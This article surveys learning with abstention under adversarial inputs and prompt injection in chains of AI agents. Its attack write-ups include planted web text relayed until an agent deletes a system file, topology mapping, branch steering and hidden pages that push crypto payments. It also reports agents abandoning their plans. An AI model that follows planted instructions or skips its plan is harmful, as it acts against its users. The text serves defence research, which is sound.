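These results assume that some rule in the class is always right. If the best rule instead has an error rate of η on both normal and hostile data, then for some classes no learner can guarantee that its error and rejection rates add up to less than √(η/8), even with unlimited data. The learner can no longer rule out a candidate rule for disagreeing with a few training examples, so it has to guard against many more candidates.

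If η is 1%, √η is 10%, so a small imperfection in ordinary use becomes a large one under attack. Once the constants are included, the lower limit is 3.5%. Rejectron guarantees only that errors are at most about 30% and rejections at most about 57%, even with unlimited data.

Random mistakes in the training labels do less harm. If each label is more likely to be right than wrong, a developer can use extra training data to correct the mistakes and restore the original guarantee.

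### Letters, repeated and capitalised

The team tested the idea on handwritten letters, using 56,000 images of eight lower-case letters for training. For the attack, they found one image of each letter that the classifier got wrong and made 3,000 copies, changing a single pixel in each by at most 4 of 256 brightness levels. They mixed these with an equal number of normal images. In another test, they replaced the copies with capital letters.

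They compared their method with SelectiveNet, a leading abstention system at the time, which decides what to refuse without looking at the test batch. The table shows SelectiveNet's results.

| Test images | Rejected | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Normal lower-case letters | 21.08% | 0.02% |
| Half normal, half capitals | 45.89% | 0.81% |
| Half normal, half repeated errors | 24.04% | 76.78% |

SelectiveNet worked well on capitals, which look unfamiliar, but failed on the repeated errors. The team's own method, a simplified, single-round variant of Rejectron, trained a second classifier to distinguish training images from test images and rejected those that were clearly test images. With a suitable threshold, it made few errors and rejected few normal letters in both tests.

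Thousands of near-identical copies are probably the easiest attack for such a method to detect, and an attacker could use more varied images. The theorem also covers attacks with varied images, but it applies to the full algorithm, which the team did not run.

### What a pipeline would have to supply

Some pipelines can wait for a batch. The purchasing program, for example, could collect all the bids before scoring any, although 30 bids would be far too few for a useful guarantee. A car can't wait for its next thousand camera frames before it brakes. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a system that must answer at once could run the check later, such as once a day. A delayed check works for removing an offensive image, but a company may not be able to recover a payment the next day.

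The rule that determines the correct label also has to stay the same. Goldwasser and colleagues mention the legal definition of an illegal image, under which the label depends only on the image until the law changes. Whether a bid is good value depends on current prices, so last year's labels may be wrong today. The theory also assumes that every input has a correct label, so it doesn't cover inputs without one, such as television static.

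The system may refuse any number of hostile inputs. Its rejection rate on Q is at most its rejection rate on P plus the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. In the example with the 7.6% guarantee, if an attacker replaced 4,000 of the 10,000 inputs, the system could refuse all 4,000, along with up to about 760 normal ones.

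A pipeline still has to handle the inputs that the system refuses. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, suggest a cautious default action or human review. Human review requires a person, and the pipeline was built to run without one.

### Refusals as a weapon

An attacker who can't cause wrong answers can still cause refusals. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each refused input, 4,000 of them take about 333 hours, while the attacker may have generated them in minutes. Legitimate inputs that the system refused wait in the same queue. Discarding every refused input avoids the queue but loses the legitimate ones, and approving them all by default lets the attacker's inputs through.

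An attacker can also use refusals to harm a chosen victim. In the interval example with no "yes" examples, the model refuses every input in a gap that contains more than k inputs. An attacker who can guess which gap holds a competitor's honest input can send k + 1 inputs to that gap, and the model will refuse them all, including the competitor's. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it limits only how many normal inputs the system refuses, regardless of who sent them.

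Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, put a price on refusals. Each refusal costs a fixed amount α, and each error costs 1. Their algorithm chooses refusals to minimise the average cost in the worst case, over all the rules that agree with the training data. With probability at least 1 − δ,

average cost ≤ α × (share of inputs altered) + (2d log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ)) / n

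With d = 2, n = 10,000, α = 0.1, δ = 1% and 40% of the inputs altered, the bound is about 0.04 + 0.006 = 0.046. The second term is proportional to d/n, up to logarithmic factors, as in ordinary learning. This doesn't contradict the square-root limit, because Kalai and Kanade bound the total loss on the actual batch and give no separate guarantee for refusals on normal data.

The attacker controls the first term, so the damage depends mostly on how much is lost when the system refuses to answer. *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where very little is lost. A computer can save time by guessing which way a program will branch and starting work on that branch early. If it declines to guess, it loses only the time it would have saved.

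### Refusing the whole batch

In testable learning with distribution shift (TDS), the system accepts or rejects a test set as a whole. It must be accurate when it accepts, and it must accept when the test inputs come from the training distribution. An attacker who adds a few strange inputs makes the distributions differ, and the system may then reject the whole set, including the honest inputs. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) discusses a "tolerant" version that must also accept test sets close to the training data, which makes this attack harder.

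Researchers introduced TDS because it seemed easier to compute than PQ learning. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) proved in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that it is no easier unless one makes assumptions about the training data. A TDS system that rejects a test set has detected a difference between test and training inputs. Their method uses many such detections to divide the inputs into regions, and refuses to answer only in regions where test inputs greatly outnumber training inputs.

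Both problems are therefore thought to be intractable even for halfspaces, rules that separate two classes with a flat boundary. Klivans and colleagues found an efficient method for halfspaces when the learner can query the labels of inputs of its choice before it sees the test set. Chandrasekaran and colleagues instead assume that the training data follow a known, well-behaved distribution, which makes PQ learning much faster for several classes of rules.

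The standard TDS guarantee is also weaker when even the best rule makes errors. It allows about three times that rule's error rate, even if nothing has changed between training and testing. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) proposes a stricter measure that lowers this to about twice.

### One input at a time

In *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) consider inputs that arrive one by one rather than in a batch. An attacker may insert any number of their own inputs among the normal ones. For each input, the system answers or abstains, then learns the correct label. Every wrong answer counts as an error, but an abstention counts only if the input was normal.

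The system tracks which rules fit all the labels so far. It abstains if a lot of uncertainty about the true rule would remain whichever label is correct. Otherwise it gives the answer that would leave more uncertainty, so a mistake would eliminate many rules. Repeating an input that caused an error no longer helps an attacker, because the system learns the correct label after the first copy.

Blanchard and colleagues have the strongest results so far. If the system knows the distribution of normal inputs, its number of wrong answers over T rounds is at most

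d log(1 + β) / log(4/3)

and the expected number of normal inputs it refuses is at most 2T/β, where the operator chooses β. The proof uses a measure of uncertainty that starts below (1 + β)^d, never falls below 1 and shrinks by at least a quarter with every wrong answer. For d = 2 and a million rounds, setting β to a million gives at most 96 wrong answers and an average of at most two refusals of normal inputs. This holds even if the attacker adapts to the system's earlier answers.

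The results are much worse if the system doesn't know the distribution of normal inputs. Edelman and Goel proved in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) that the total number of errors and false refusals must then grow at least as fast as √T, even for some classes with d = 1. Yu and Blanchard gave the first method that works for every class with a finite VC dimension, and its total grows roughly as T^(3/4). Blanchard and colleagues closed the gap between these two rates for attackers who choose all their inputs in advance. Their method makes on the order of T^a wrong answers and dT^(1−a) false refusals, for any 0 ≤ a < 1, and no method can do better in general. The table shows these quantities for d = 2 and a million rounds, ignoring constants.

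| a | Wrong answers | Normal inputs refused |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 100 | 20,000 |
| 1/2 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 2/3 | 10,000 | 200 |

Until recently, almost all of these results required some rule in the class to be always right. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) also considers noisy labels. *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (Montasser, 2026) allows the attacker to choose any labels and to adapt. Its method covers halfspaces and some simple neural networks. Ignoring constants and the complexity of the class, the method can keep false refusals to about T^(2/3) in T rounds, and wrong answers to about T^(2/3) more than the best rule in the class would give. For a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000.

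All these methods need a source of correct labels. Some versions need them only when the system answers, which helps if nobody investigates refused inputs. A computer automatically registers which way a program branched, but a purchasing department may not discover for months that a supplier's certificates were false, and the attacker can repeat the trick until then.

### Stopping partway through a task

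An agent that takes many actions in a row can refuse by stopping. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends Rejectron to agents that learn by imitating an expert. The learner gets recordings of the expert's actions in one environment. It also gets recordings from a new environment, but these show only the situations the expert encountered, such as dashcam footage without the steering commands.

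The algorithm, SeqRejectron, selects a small set of alternative policies that fit the training recordings as well as the agent's own policy does. The agent stops the first time they don't all choose the same action. The number of alternatives needed doesn't depend on the length of the task. The agent is proven to stop rarely in the original environment and to do nearly as well as the expert in the new one until it stops.

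Their measure doesn't count what happens after that point. Their example is a self-driving car that meets a blizzard and safely pulls over. But stopping can do harm, as when a car stops in a motorway lane or a program stops after sending a payment but before recording it. An attacker who can trigger a disagreement can choose when the system stops.

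## How does planted text spread through a chain of AI agents, and what contains it?

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a browser or a payment service. Companies often divide a job among several agents. For example, one reads web pages, another plans the work and a third carries it out. An agent can only stop in time if it has some sign that something has gone wrong. In a chain, that sign often gets lost because the agent that takes the harmful action never reads the planted text.

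### From a web page to a deleted file

Liang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Trust Your Upstream*, traced a planted instruction through LangManus, a framework for building teams of agents. They first tried two known attacks, one of which uses fake pop-up windows. The attacks succeeded 37% to 77% of the time against agents working alone, but never led to a harmful action in LangManus or two other team frameworks. The pop-up fooled LangManus's browser agent, but the instruction didn't spread beyond that agent.

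The researchers then disguised the instruction as a routine task for the other agents. The browser agent extracted it from the page and passed it to the supervisor agent. The supervisor forwarded it to the planner, which decided that the task required deleting a system file. The planner assigned the deletion to the file manager, which carried it out.

At the start of this chain, a program could easily record that the text came from a website. But the browser agent's report is new text from a trusted agent, and it won't carry the web page's label unless the software copies it over. A filter that looks for suspicious wording may also miss the instruction once an agent has paraphrased it. The planner then receives what looks like an ordinary request from its supervisor, and the file manager receives an order from the planner, whose orders it is supposed to follow.

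Computer security researchers have long called this the "confused deputy" problem. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a case where a component with few privileges gets a more powerful one to misuse its authority.

Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, report that current frameworks lack three checks. The frameworks don't separate outside data from instructions in the text an agent reads. They can't prove which agent sent a message, because they identify agents by their place in the workflow. They also don't force later agents to follow the plan. The team found that agents abandoned their plan early in 56 of 147 recorded runs with no attacker. In one, the coordinating agent planned four searches and then answered without doing any of them. An attacker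 may therefore only need to trigger a failure that already happens by accident.

### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose a planted instruction must pass through three stages, and each lets it through 60% of the time. If the stages fail independently, the chance that it gets through all three is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 21.6%. If all three run the same model and make the same mistakes, a text that gets past the first stage also gets past the other two, so the chance can be as high as 60%. Adding more stages of the same kind wouldn't help in that case.

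Real chains probably fall somewhere in between. If half of the attacker's texts pass each stage 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time, the average is still 60% per stage, but the chance of getting through all three is (0.9³ + 0.3³) / 2 = 37.8%. An attacker who learns which texts are in the better half can use only those and succeed 72.9% of the time.

With ten unrelated texts instead of one, the chance that at least one gets through all three independent stages rises from 21.6% to 91%. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* cites figures for Claude Opus 4.5 working as a coding agent. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rates for ten and a hundred would have been 38% and 99%. The attempts evidently tended to fail together, but repeating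 them still raised the success rate substantially.

### A checker with the planner's weakness

In *PlanFlip*, Wang (2026) studied shared failures in pipelines where the same model acted as planner, executor and critic. The critic checks whether the work still matches the user's goal. The planted text reached the planner disguised as tool output, and it replaced the goal, changed the priorities, supplied false facts or redefined the planner's role. Wang ran 3,479 trials with nine models, but in only four simulated scenarios, such as writing a financial report or planning a trip.

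With GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, the critic flagged at most 5% of the attacked plans for any type of attack, although 45% to 77% of the steps had changed. Steps can change without making a plan worse, so Wang had two different models judge the plans. Both rated the attacked plans as further from the user's goal, and their scores agreed closely. The plans from another model, DeepSeek-R1, didn't change under any of the attacks.

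The paper counts an attack as successful when the pipeline's own critic marks the plan as off course or unsafe. In a working pipeline, that mark means the check has succeeded. GPT-5's attack success rate, the highest in the paper at 68%, may therefore partly reflect that it is a better critic. That possibility weakens the paper's conclusion that more capable models are more vulnerable.

The evidence for shared blind spots is stronger, because it doesn't depend on the critic. Two of Wang's remedies compare the plan with one from a different model and check each step against the original goal. They detected up to 100% of the attacks and did better than same-model checks in 15 of 16 comparisons. Committees of different judge models resisted injections better than single judges for a similar reason. But Wang cites evidence that models with similar training make similar errors, so a second model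 isn't a fully independent check.

### Attacks that use the layout

Liang and colleagues studied whether an outsider could plan a route through a team of agents without access to its internals. Their simulated attacker sends ordinary-looking requests through the system's public interface, asking the agents to report their roles and whom they exchange messages with. A language model combines the answers into a map. The attacker then picks an agent that reads outside content, a target with useful powers, and a path between them.

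To choose the path, the researchers give each agent a contamination level T between 0 (clean) and 1 (fully under the attacker's influence). In each round, an agent's level rises according to

new T = T + (1 − T) × (average T of the agents that feed it)^p

where p is greater than 1, so weak influence fades quickly. Suppose p is 1.4 and a clean agent receives messages from two others, one of which is fully contaminated. Its level rises to 0.5^1.4 = 0.38 after one round and 0.61 after two, if the other two agents don't change. With four feeders instead of two, the first-round level would be only 0.14. The model therefore favours routes through agents that listen to few others. It is a planning aid for the attacker rather than a measurement of what agents do.

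The attack succeeded 40% to 78% of the time on the three frameworks, which the researchers arranged in five layouts. On two real applications, one for research and one for trading, it succeeded 85% of the time across 20 scenarios. Liang and colleagues also built a prototype defence that limits how much agents trust each other. It blocked 94.8% of the attacks in preliminary tests.

The mapping step requires a system that outsiders can query. A supplier who can only submit a document can't map the system this way, but its layout may be easy to guess if the company uses a public framework with default settings.

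### Signatures, filters and permissions

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, measured injection between agents separately from injection through outside data. They built a simulated team of six agents that analyses financial filings, and tried 14 types of attack, with 50 texts per type, on three older models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B). For each type they report only the highest success rate among the three models, so the rate for a typical model is probably lower. But they didn't adapt the texts during the tests, and an attacker who did could do more damage.

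Planted instructions succeeded 31% of the time in messages between agents and 43% of the time in tool outputs such as retrieved documents. The table shows how four defences changed these rates. In the last row, the attacker manipulates how the coordinating agent assigns, combines or ends work.

| Route of the attack | No added defence | Signed messages | Filters between agents | Limited permissions | Traffic monitoring | All four |
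|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User input | 19% | 19% | 8.4% | 19% | 14% | 3.8% |
| Tool outputs | 43% | 43% | 9.5% | 34% | 38% | 4.6% |
| Messages between agents | 31% | 2.8% | 31% | 31% | 24% | 1.2% |
| Coordinator's decisions | 28% | 18% | 22% | 16% | 4.5% | 3.4% |

Paul and Nandy report that the success rate across all 14 attack types fell from 31.2% to 4.2%. The figures in the last column average 3.2%, not 4.2%, when weighted by the number of attack types, but the improvement is large either way.

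The result for signed messages is harder to explain because a signature proves only who sent a message, as with KV caches. An agent that has followed a planted instruction can still sign its next message. Paul and Nandy's system also records which agents contributed to each message, which may explain some of the effect.

Bappy and colleagues tracked planted text through a larger simulated team of ten agents, running GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Kimi K2.5. Text from a web page typically travelled four to six hops. Once it had taken hold, the team recovered the correct answer less than 10% of the time. The paper's figures are inconsistent in two places, so they warrant some caution. It calls web injection the most effective attack, at 61% to 72%, but reports higher rates for the other three types. It also reports 1,080 attack runs, but the experiment it describes adds up to 720.

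### Which safeguard did the work?

Safin and colleagues tested safeguards one at a time in a chain of four agents. A supervisor assigns the task, a researcher gathers information, a validator approves or rejects the proposed action, and an executor carries it out on a copy of an email database. Before it acts, the executor can require a signed, single-use token that ties the approval to a particular task. It can also require a separate policy check, in which ordinary software looks up whether the task permits that action on that data.

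In the first attack, the researchers replaced the validator with a routine that held the token-signing key and approved everything. Without safeguards, all the unsafe actions went ahead. Tokens alone made no difference, because the false validator could sign its own approvals. The policy check stopped every unsafe action, with or without tokens.

This small test of a simple point used 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe, and the team compared the safeguards only once. The researchers deliberately compromised the validator, so the 100% failure rate without safeguards doesn't measure how often a real validator would be compromised. They also derived the first version of the policy from the same labels they used to score the results, which guaranteed a perfect score. A second policy, which listed permitted actions without using the labels, also stopped every unsafe action, but it was written by the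 same people who had written the tasks.

In the second attack, the researcher agent retrieved a document with a forged approval. This never caused an unsafe action, even without safeguards, but it led the validator to block about half of the legitimate tasks as suspicious. That would be enough for an attacker who only wants to disrupt the work, like those who flood a system that can refuse to answer.

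Adding a model that removed forged approvals before the validator saw them cut the share of legitimate tasks that were blocked from 49% to 7%. The validator then approved about 4% of the unsafe tasks, up from none, but the policy check stopped them. The forged approvals were conspicuous, so subtler ones might get past the added model more often. The policy check doesn't depend on recognising them because it never reads the retrieved text.

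### Attacks outside the laboratory

Criminals have started planting text for AI agents to read. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for this kind of attack. These pages and tools are evidence of attempts, but they don't show how often an agent has paid.

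Researchers have demonstrated many more attacks than they have found in use. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four teams that broke AI agents, each in a different way, within ten days in July 2026. Their targets included Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, and the memory that agents keep between tasks. A year earlier, Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", listed more than a dozen affected products in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025). He notes that the companies fixed almost all of these problems promptly, usually by closing the route through which stolen data left the system. After such a fix, the model could still follow planted instructions, but the attacker no longer received any data.

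### Keeping instructions apart from data

Those repairs resemble a broader group of defences designed to limit what planted text can do once it reaches a model. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes six such designs. In one, the agent plans which tools to use before it reads any outside data. Planted text in a calendar then can't make the agent use a tool outside the plan, although it can change what the agent writes in an email that the plan includes.

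CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, goes further by also tracking where each piece of data came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about a meeting:

1. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program. The program fetches the last email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder.
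2. Ordinary software, called an interpreter, runs the program one step at a time. The planning model never sees the email.
3. To extract the address, the interpreter calls a second model, which reads the email but can't use any tools. Its answer has to be an email address.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. The address came from the email, so it gets the same untrusted label.
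5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks a rule that allows only trusted recipients. If it doesn't recognise the address, it asks the user for approval.

The second model may still be fooled into returning the attacker's address. Willison's earlier design, which had the two models but not the labels, would have sent the message there. In CaMeL, the label shows that the address came from outside, and it stays attached through every step. Software maintains the label, so its persistence doesn't depend on any model.

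The protection is only as good as the rules, which somebody has to write and update. Willison also worries that people who are constantly asked to approve actions will start to approve everything. An unattended pipeline has no one to ask, so the program has to either block the action or risk allowing it.

CaMeL's developers tested it on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks in areas such as banking, travel and workplace chat. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* reports that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. None of the attacks it was designed to stop succeeded. Later tests by other researchers found similar security but a much larger drop in completed tasks.

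### Permissions tied to the task

A less restrictive approach is to let the agent plan as it goes but allow only the actions that the current task needs. An agent summarising an invoice, for example, can read one file but cannot send money. Progent, one of the best-known systems of this kind, checks every tool call against rules that a language model writes for each task and can change as the work proceeds. DRIFT makes an initial plan with limits on actions and data, then has a model judge any departures from it. ROPE accepts a sensitive value, such as a payee's account number, only if it traces back to the user.

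*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested all of these against an attacker that adapts. A language model rewrote each planted text over six rounds, given only the number of its attempts that had succeeded. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan as it goes, and introduced 60 harder tasks that do. These tasks also include helpful instructions from outside, such as a shop's request to log in before paying, so an agent can't ignore every instruction it finds.

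The first two columns of figures come from Ma and colleagues' tests with GPT-5.4-mini on AgentDojo tasks, and the last from Li and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o. Both completed-task columns cover runs without an attack.

| Defence | AgentDojo tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded | Open-ended tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2% | 8.7% | 53.3% |
| CaMeL | 52.6% | 1.8% | 0% |
| Progent | 73.7% | 1.5% | 6.7% |
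| DRIFT | 50.9% | 1.0% | 30.0% |
| ROPE | 66.7% | 1.8% | – |

Across five models, attacks on CaMeL succeeded at most 1.8% of the time. But CaMeL completed none of the open-ended tasks with any of the four models Li and colleagues tried, because it fixes its program before the agent learns what the task requires. Progent kept most of its usefulness on simple tasks but lost it on harder ones. With more tools to choose from, its rules gradually blocked actions the agent needed. ROPE did well in a separate run on the open-ended tasks, completing 43.3% with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 46.7% without a defence. But Ma and colleagues also developed ROPE, so its results need an independent test.

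These defences may not be worth using with newer models. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed only 1.8% of the planted instructions without any defence. CaMeL lowered this to 0.5%, but the share of tasks completed fell from 70.2% to 40.4%. However, an attacker who hopes to redirect a large payment could try far more than six rounds, and a rule in ordinary code doesn't become weaker after a thousand attempts. The extra protection therefore makes most sense for actions that are costly and hard to reverse.

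*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* reports a small test in which Progent, used with a small open model, cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. Its authors work for a company that builds similar tools. An attack designed to make Progent loosen its rules succeeded only 2.6% of the time, possibly because its milder wording was also less persuasive to the agent. The agent completed 27% of its tasks under attack, down from 45%, and the defended runs needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model.

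Permissions work best when the user's request is precise. Ma and colleagues sorted tasks by how much the user leaves to outside text. With an undefended GPT-4o-mini, a standard attack succeeded 43% of the time when the request specified the action and all its details. The rate was 64% when a detail, such as the amount of a bill, had to come from a file, and 88% when the user told the agent to do whatever a document asked. Requests of this last kind give the software little basis for deciding which permissions to grant. With Progent, fewer than 10% of attacks on these tasks succeeded for four of the five models, but 5 of 24 succeeded for the fifth.

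### Choosing among approved steps

A fixed plan can handle surprises better if it includes alternatives. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies this idea to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planning model writes a program with branches for the different things that might appear, and a second model looks at the screen and reports which case applies. Planted text can't add a new action, but an attacker can still use what the paper calls branch steering, such as putting a fake button on a page to lead the agent into a dangerous branch that the plan already contains.

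In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) wrote 101 tasks to measure branch steering. Separating instructions from data did almost nothing to stop it. In the 74 attacks they ran on both systems, an ordinary agent failed 90.5% of the time and the CaMeL-style agent, which separates the two, failed 87.8% of the time, a difference of two cases.

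Their own design, COBRA, also fixes in advance what each branch may do, including which destinations and values it may use. If a branch may only send a refund to the customer's original card, an attacker who steers the agent into that branch still can't choose another account. No attacks succeeded in the team's tests, and the agent kept 97% of its usefulness on harmless tasks, but as with ROPE, the same team designed both the defence and the test.

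### Narrow messages between stages

Restricting what stages can send each other also limits the spread of planted text. An agent that may only answer "yes" or "no" cannot pass on an instruction, even if the planted text controls it completely. A score from 1 to 10 allows the attacker at most ten outcomes. A date or an amount allows many more, but the next stage still receives only a date or an amount. Ordinary software can check the format, and the check works the same way whether the agent's input looked normal or was thirty pages of nonsense.

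*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* combines this with isolation. A separate model processes each outside document and returns a restricted result, and a later stage combines the results. A hostile document can falsify its own result, but the model that reads it processes no other document.

In the purchasing example, the company could give each bid its own reading model and replace the one-page summary with fields for the price, the delivery date and certificate numbers. No field would then accept the jumble of characters that raised the judge model's score. A "remarks" field would let it back in, even with a length limit. The filters that Paul and Nandy placed between agents check the format and length of each message, but they also rely on a classifier to spot instructions in text, and an attacker who adapts can often get past a classifier.

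Narrow messages also exclude useful information that nobody planned for, such as a supplier's warning that a part contains a hazardous material. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* says that its patterns prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks (quoted in Willison, 2025, a post with the same title). A company has to decide in advance what information each stage needs, which is easier for invoices than for open-ended research.

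### The lethal trifecta

Willison advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid giving one agent three abilities at once: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. He calls this combination the lethal trifecta. With all three, someone can plant text that makes the agent find private data and send it out. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft, because the agent then has no private data to steal, no planted text to read or no way to send the data out.

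The three are easy to combine by accident. Willison's examples include a tool for the code-hosting site GitHub that could read public comments anyone can write, open private projects and publish changes. An email account also provides all three. Outside communication includes less obvious routes, such as loading an image from a web address that contains the stolen data, or showing the user a link to click.

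Applying the rule to each agent separately may not be enough. If one agent reads web pages, a second searches customer records and a third sends emails, no single agent has all three abilities, but the chain does. Planted text can travel from the first agent to the others through their messages, as it did in LangManus. The rule has to apply to the whole chain, unless the messages between agents are too restricted to carry an instruction or private data.

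The rule protects against data theft but little else. The attack on LangManus deleted a file without sending anything out, and the dishonest supplier needed no private data to win an order. To prevent those harms, the company would have to restrict which files the agent can delete and which orders the purchasing program can place.

### False facts in permitted fields

None of these defences can check whether data is true. If a supplier's document gives a false certificate number, a reading model that works perfectly will copy it into the right field, CaMeL will label it as coming from the supplier, and the format check will accept it. If the purchasing rules allow orders based on what suppliers claim about themselves, the false claim will win the supplier the order without any planted instruction. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* points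 out that such defences also do nothing about misleading text. For example, a poisoned document can produce a false summary, a problem CaMeL's developers explicitly left out.

The labels can also be wrong from the start. These systems usually trust whatever the user types, so text that a user pastes in from a website gets the user's authority. Information can leak without passing through a labelled value, too. The CaMeL paper shows that an attacker can learn something about private data from whether a program stops with an error.

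Many jobs require an agent to act on outside data, such as paying the amount on a bill. A rule can limit the loss by allowing payments only to known suppliers and only up to a maximum, but a dishonest supplier can still overcharge up to that limit. To catch this, the company needs a record that the supplier doesn't control, such as its own copy of the agreed price. It can check a certificate with the body that issued it.
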